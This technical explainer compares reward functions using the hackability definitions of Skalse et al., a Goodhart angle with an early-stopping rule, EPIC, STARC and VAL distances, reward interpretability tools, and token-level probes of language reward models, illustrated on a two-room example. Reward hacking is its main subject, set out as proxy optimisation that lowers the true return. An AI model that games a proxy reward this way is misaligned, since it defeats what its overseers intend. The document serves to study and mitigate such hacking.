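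"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that, over the set of all policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they order policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same return. Unhackable means that no change of policy raises one return while lowering the other. Each reward function divides the polytope of achievable occupancy measures into parallel slices of equal return. If the two functions' slices are at an angle, they cross inside the polytope, and moving in some direction near the crossing raises one return while lowering the other. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because each of these sets contains a small region of full dimension.

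Two rewards can be unhackable on a finite set of policies but hackable when more policies are allowed. If the agent can use only the four corner policies in the two rooms, R₁ and R₄ are unhackable. Both rank πA first, and R₁ gives the other three equal value, so it never reverses R₄'s ranking of πB above shuttling. If we also allow a policy that goes to A 10% of the time and shuttles otherwise, the two rewards rank it and πB in opposite orders. R₁ gives the new policy 0.9 and πB 0, while R₄ gives the new policy 0.9 and πB 8.91.

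Skalse, Howe and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized". They concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward as evidence of hackability even if training would never find it. Their example is a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

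A yes-or-no definition also ignores the size of the possible loss. R₄ and R₅ are hackable, but the normalised gap shows that improving the return under R₅ can lower the return under R₄ by at most 2% of R₄'s return range. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of hacking, which is based on a reference policy, is less strict. Under that definition, training on R₅ instead of R₄ would be hacking only if the reference policy had a return above 8.91 out of a possible 9.

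### Goodhart's law as an angle

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. Karwowski and colleagues explain it with the angle between the parts of the proxy and the true reward that lie along the polytope. This angle is itself a STARC distance. They model training as *steepest ascent*, which always moves the occupancy measure in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. Inside the polytope, this is the proxy's own direction, so the true return also rises if the angle is less than 90°. Each time the path reaches a new side of the polytope, it has to turn and continue along that side, and the new direction may lower the true return.

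This happens in the two rooms if R₁ is the true reward, R₂ is the proxy and training starts from a random policy. The angle is 73°, so the true return rises at first.

| Point on the path | Return under R₂ (proxy) | Return under R₁ (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 4.66 | 1.55 |
| First side: the agent no longer returns from B | 14.45 | 2.96 |
| First edge: the agent no longer returns from A either | 14.99 | 3.01 |
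| πB | 18 | 0 |

Until the agent reaches the edge, staying longer in both rooms improves both returns. After that, it can raise the proxy return only by going to B more often and A less often.

Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a rule for stopping early. Suppose we know that the true reward is at an angle of at most θ from the proxy. A step at an angle α to the proxy could then be at an angle of α + θ to the true reward, and it could lower the true return if the sum is more than 90°. This is the same as cos α < sin θ, so training should stop when

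gain in proxy return / distance moved < sin θ × (length of the proxy's part along the polytope)

For θ = 73°, sin θ is 0.96. On the three stretches of the path in the two rooms, cos α is 1, 0.85 and 0.38, so the rule stops training at the first side. The agent keeps a true return of 2.96, which is close to the best on this path but far below the 9 that πA would earn.

In their experiments on random pairs of reward functions, the rule prevented every such fall in the true return. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of the environment, because it stops training as soon as the return could start to fall under any possible true reward within the angle θ. The loss was smaller when θ was small. The guarantee requires a reliable upper limit on θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating this limit from the method and data used to learn the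 reward, or from expert judgements of the true reward. If the estimate is too low, the result can be as bad as training without the rule.

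## What each comparison tells a person

The angle of 73° between R₁ and R₂ is enough to decide when training should stop, but it wouldn't help an engineer find the mistake in R₂. How useful a comparison is to the person reading it depends on whether they can state the result in a sentence, whether it shows what would happen if an agent optimised the wrong reward function, whether it shows where the two reward functions differ, and whether they can check it against their own judgement.

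The table gathers the results for the two rooms. Its last column puts each result for R₁ and R₂ into words.

| | R₁ and R₂ | R₁ and R₃ | R₄ and R₅ | R₁ and R₂ in a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-action pairs that differ | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | The rewards differ on one of the six pairs. |
| EPIC distance | 0.59 | 0 | 0.006 | The canonical rewards have a correlation of 0.31. |
| Total variation between the best policies | 1 | 0 | 1 | The two best policies have no state-action pair in common. |
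| Largest return gap | 18 | 1 | 0.09 | A policy's two returns can be up to 18 apart. |
| STARC distance (half the normalised gap) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.01 | Some change of policy that doesn't lower the return under R₂ loses at least 75% of R₁'s return range. |
| Regret, as a share of the return range | 100% | 0% | 1% | Training on R₂ loses all the return available under R₁. |

Most of these sentences would make sense to someone who has never seen the formulas, but the one for EPIC wouldn't, because a correlation between canonical rewards doesn't describe anything the agent does or receives. A STARC distance based on VAL has the same problem. Rollout agreement is easy to state if the sentence names the policy, as in "R₁ and R₂ give every rollout of πA the same return."

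### What happens if an agent optimises the wrong reward

The last row gives the answer to this question for fully trained agents, so we can judge the other rows against it. Counting pairs ranks the three comparisons in the reverse of the last row's order.

EPIC ranks all three correctly, but its distance of 0.59 does not translate directly into lost return. An evaluator can only compare it with other distances measured under the same coverage distribution.

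The distance between the best policies can't distinguish a disastrous difference in return from a near-tie. The largest return gap can, but it puts the harmless R₃ further from R₁ than R₅ is from R₄. A gap of 18 is also hard to interpret without knowing that R₁'s returns span a range of 9.

The numbers in the STARC row are in the correct order and can be read directly as shares of the return range. The largest possible regret is between one and two times the share shown. This measure is conservative because it covers every change of policy, including changes that training would never produce.

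Regret is the most exact of the six comparisons but also the narrowest, since it covers only agents that find the best policy in one environment.

These three pairs of reward functions were chosen to be difficult, so simple comparisons fail more often in the table than they usually would. Skalse and colleagues tested random reward functions and found that the L₂ distance between rescaled rewards correlated fairly well with regret, even without canonicalisation.

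### Where the rewards differ

A list of disputed state-action pairs answers this question most directly. For R₁ and R₂, the list has one entry, staying in B, which is worth 0 under one function and 2 under the other. An engineer can see from it which number to change. For R₁ and R₃, the list has six entries, but none of them needs changing.

Canonicalisation removes those six false alarms but makes the remaining entries harder to interpret. After EPIC's canonicalisation, R₁ and R₂ differ on all six transitions. Staying in A is worth 1 under both, but its canonical values are 0.8 and 0.5, because EPIC subtracts an average that includes the reward for staying in B. The biggest difference is still for staying in B, but the next biggest is for leaving B, where the original rewards agree.

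VAL moves the disagreement altogether. We can see this by splitting a return gap into its parts. The gap between a policy's returns under R₁ and R₂ is a sum over state-action pairs, and each pair contributes

η(s, a) × (R₂ − R₁)(s, a)

An evaluator can list these contributions by size. The table lists them this way for πB, first with the original rewards and then with the canonical ones. The VAL column uses the reference policy that goes to A and stays in whichever room it is in.

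| Contribution to the gap | Original rewards | After EPIC's canonicalisation | After VAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| πB: going to B | 0 | 0.6 | 18 |
| πB: staying in B | 18 | 14.4 | 0 |
| πB: total | 18 | 15 | 18 |
| πA: total | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| πB's total minus πA's | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The last row is the same in every column because canonicalisation doesn't change how much better one policy is than another. But the whole disagreement is about staying in B with the original rewards, and about going to B after VAL. An employer could make the same kind of change by replacing a salary with a signing bonus that employees have to repay if they leave. The job would be worth the same, but the money would arrive earlier.

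If shaping doesn't count as a real difference, there is more than one correct answer to where the rewards differ. A single entry in EPIC's canonical reward no longer has a plain meaning, which is the usual objection to canonical rewards. The objection applies only partly to VAL, whose entries have a clear meaning but describe a decision and its consequences instead of a single reward. For example, VAL's entries for going to B are −9 under R₁ and 9 under R₂, which means that an agent would lose 9 or gain 9 by going to B once and then following the reference policy.

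An occupancy difference is also easy to show as a map of where each policy spends its time. In the map for R₁ and R₂, one policy spends 90% of its discounted time in A and the other spends 90% in B. The map for R₄ and R₅ is identical, so nobody could tell from the two maps which one comes from a serious error, or which reward caused it.

### Showing the policy on which two rewards disagree most

The linear program that finds the largest return gap also finds a policy that produces it. For the reward function that adds 5 to R₁ for returning from A, that policy moves back and forth between the hall and A. The whole gap of about 23.7 comes from returning from A, which the policy does a discounted total of 4.74 times, for an extra 5 each time. A person who watches a few steps of this policy and sees where the gap comes from knows what is wrong.

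With R₁ and R₃, the same procedure gives a misleading result. Every policy has a gap of 1, so the program could return any of them. If it returns πA, going to A contributes 3.5 and staying there contributes −4.5, which looks like two serious errors that happen to cancel. Showing the two policies with the highest and lowest difference between the normalised returns, instead of a single policy, avoids this problem. For R₁ and R₃, this difference is the same for all policies, so there is nothing to show.

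For R₁ and R₂, the two policies are πA and πB. R₁ gives πA 100% of its return range and πB 0%, while R₂ gives πA 50% and πB 100%. A person can watch both agents and decide which is behaving better, even without the intended reward function in a form that a computer can evaluate.

In a large environment, an evaluator would have to train these policies on the difference between the two rewards. Finding a policy on which the rewards clearly disagree is conclusive, but training can fail, so the rewards may still disagree even if it finds no such policy.

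### Making a reward function readable

Researchers have also tried to make reward functions easier to inspect, so that a person could judge one without comparing it to another. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) applies *saliency maps*, which show how strongly a network's output responds to each part of an image. In one task, an agent in a grid gets 1 for reaching a goal square, which appears in one of two corners, and 0 otherwise. The map showed that the learned reward function used mainly the image of the next state, where the agent covers the goal on arrival. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network was giving 1 whenever it couldn't see a goal.

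When the researchers removed the goal from handmade images, the network gave a reward close to 1. When they added a second goal, it gave a reward close to 0 even as the agent reached the first. The network had learned the wrong rule, rewarding the absence of a visible goal instead of the agent reaching one. Yet in a new environment with two goals, where the learned rewards were badly off, policies trained on them did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the true reward. The learned reward would fail if the environment contained an object that removed all the goals, since an agent would go straight to that object.

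Michaud and colleagues found a similar pattern in the video game Seaquest, where the learned reward function relied on the score display. Removing the display made the function's output much noisier, but a policy trained on the noisy rewards got 58% of the return of a policy trained on the true reward, compared with 41% when the display was there. These are single figures from difficult training problems, so the increase probably means little, but they do show that a large change in a reward function's output need not make the trained agent worse. The researchers conclude that their methods find important differences along with many irrelevant ones, and suggest EPIC as a starting point for separating them.

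Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use shaping to make the reward simpler before anyone looks at it. They search for the potential Φ that makes the result easiest to read:

minimise over Φ the average of |R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)|

This favours *sparse* rewards, which are zero or nearly zero on most transitions. A second version favours rewards that change little from one step to the next. In the two rooms, with equal weights on the six possible transitions, the sparse version turns R₃ back into R₁. Applied to the difference R₂ − R₁, it leaves 2 for staying in B and 0 everywhere else. Reporting the shortest list of transitions is therefore a reasonable way to choose among the equally correct answers about where two rewards differ. The two reward functions need to be on the same scale first, because the search doesn't correct for scaling.

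Jenner and Gleave tested the method on a ten-by-ten grid. They hid simple reward functions under several kinds of shaping, including random shaping, and the search recovered something close to the original each time. However, reward functions learned from preferences still looked very noisy after the search, and those learned by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning were even further from the true reward. The search should have removed the noise if these functions were shaped copies of the true reward, so the remaining noise suggests that they differ from it by more than shaping.

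In mountain car, which has infinitely many transitions, Jenner and Gleave plotted the rewards along an expert's rollouts. Simplifying the reward made the plots simpler, but they can't show errors in places the expert never visits. Jenner and Gleave also warn that shaping can make training easier or harder, so an agent trained on the original reward may not behave as the simplified one suggests.

Another option is to learn a readable reward function from the start, such as a decision tree. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that this can reduce performance and favours explaining the reward function after training.

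A person can also combine reading with measuring. Gleave and colleagues suggest inspecting one reward function from a cluster of similar ones and using the regret bound to extend the conclusion to the rest. EPIC's bound is usually too loose for this, but the normalised gap would work in a small environment. For example, a person who has checked R₄ and is satisfied with it knows that training on R₅ can lose at most 2% of R₄'s return range.

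### Scoring every one-word answer

No one can list every disputed pair for language reward models, because there are too many possible answers. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, limited the answers to a single *token*, a word or piece of a word. They had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies, about 128,000 or 256,000 depending on the model, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This compares rewards action by action in a single state, without any policy.

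It also avoids the problem with R₃. If the answer ends the episode and the final state has a potential of zero, shaping adds the same amount to every answer to a prompt, so it can't change their ranking.

The ten models had all done well on the same benchmark, but their rankings differed considerably. To compare them with people, Christian and colleagues had the models score more than 7,000 items from a website where volunteers choose which of two items they rank higher. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the volunteers. Ignoring ties, this means two reward models agreed on the order of about 78% of item pairs, and a reward model and the volunteers on about 65%. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one chose "Sports bra" and another chose the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach".

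The list also showed errors that a single distance would have hidden. "Black people" ranked about 200th in the volunteers' list but averaged 6,591st in the models'. Christian and colleagues think this may be a side effect of training the models to avoid harmful answers. The volunteers aren't a representative sample, but a gap this large on a term like this still deserves attention.

Many tokens scored badly both on the original question and when it was changed to "the worst thing ever", and evasive answers such as "depends" scored well on both, so changing the question did not simply reverse the ranking. More common words also tended to score higher. After Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was, this effect was significant in two, five or eight of the ten models, depending on the question.

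One-word answers are a small and unusual part of what a language model writes, and Christian and colleagues say it is unclear how these preferences affect a trained model. When they searched for longer answers with extreme scores from one reward model, many of the highest-scoring ones were ungrammatical, and the lowest-scoring ones were mostly fragments of code. A search for the answer on which two reward models disagree most could easily find similar nonsense, so it should be limited to answers that a language model might plausibly give.

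A follow-up does something like this for single tokens. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, treat the difference between two language models as a reward. If the models give a token the probabilities p and q, then log q − log p is, up to scale and a constant for each prompt, the reward that would turn the first model into the second under a KL penalty. Used alone, this gives far too much importance to tokens that neither model would ever write. They therefore weight it by the average probability:

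½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Suppose the second model gives a useless token a probability of one in a billion and the first gives it one in a trillion. The unweighted difference is 6.9, but the weighted one is about 0.000000003. For a word whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the unweighted difference is 1.1 and the weighted one is 0.44. The weighted difference has the same form as a contribution to a return gap, which is a difference in reward multiplied by how often it applies. Weighting also makes the comparison depend on a policy again, because the weights come from the two language models.

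Christian and colleagues used this score to compare a small model from Meta's Llama family with one from Google's Gemma family. "Freedom" came first and "Love" second to last, and "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 combinations of models they tried. The ten reward models showed the same pattern, with those built on Llama ranking words about individual achievement higher and those built on Gemma ranking words about relationships higher. The difference remained when the researchers trained reward models from both families on the same preference data. An evaluator couldn't learn any of this from the distance between two such reward models alone.

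### Describing a reward model in words

Other recent work replaces the list of answers with a list of objectives. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) start from saved copies of a language model at different stages of training. Another language model is given the answers whose rewards the current list explains worst, and generates candidate objectives in plain language. The method chooses the one that reduces the error most, checks it and repeats. Chen and colleagues report that the resulting short, weighted list captures more than 90% of the reward model's behaviour. In one case study, the list showed that training was making a model more likely to discuss illegal acts.

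Two lists like this would be much easier to compare than two columns of scores. But the method measures its error on answers from one training run, so the description may be wrong for a different policy. It also accepts only objectives whose scores follow a smooth trend during training, so it might reject a form of reward hacking that appears suddenly.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) also looks for explanations in the differences between high- and low-scoring answers, and tests them by changing the answers. *reward-lens* (2026) examines the networks themselves. In two reward models with different designs, preferences built up through the layers in a similar way, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.85. This similarity doesn't show that the models prefer the same answers, and the paper doesn't present it as a general result.

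### Which comparison to use

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends combining several kinds of evaluation, because the link between a reward model and the policy it produces is unclear. The choice of evaluations depends on the policy, the dynamics and the size of the environment.

If the policy is already fixed and the environment won't change, the return gap on that policy is the right measure. Splitting the gap by state-action pair shows where it comes from, and neither calculation requires canonicalising the reward functions.

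If someone will train a new policy in a small environment with known dynamics, the normalised gap is the best choice. A computer can find it exactly, it bounds regret from above and below, and it comes with two policies that a person can watch. The regret of the best policy is worth reporting alongside it, because the normalised gap can be much more pessimistic.

If the dynamics may change in a few foreseeable ways, such as a locked door or a moved wall, the evaluator can repeat this calculation for each version of the environment. EPIC is more suitable when nobody can list the changes in advance, as long as the coverage distribution includes the transitions those changes might make possible and the reward functions give sensible values for them. If the environment is small enough, the evaluator should report a list of disputed state-action pairs along with the distance. The list may contain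 false alarms, but it doesn't leave out errors just because the agent can't reach them yet.

In a large environment with fixed dynamics, the evaluator has to estimate a STARC distance, or use DARD if neighbouring transitions have clearly different rewards. These estimates are more reliable for ranking several candidates than for approving one. It also helps to train an agent to find behaviour on which the reward functions disagree, because one convincing example is easier to act on than a distance of 0.4.

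For language models, the dynamics are simple because each token is added to the text, and shaping isn't a concern when the reward model scores whole answers. The difficulty is the number of possible answers. An evaluator can compare how two reward models rank answers from the starting model, other models and a search for high-scoring answers, then read the answers whose rankings differ most. The evaluator should repeat this during training, as the policy starts to give answers that weren't in the first sample.
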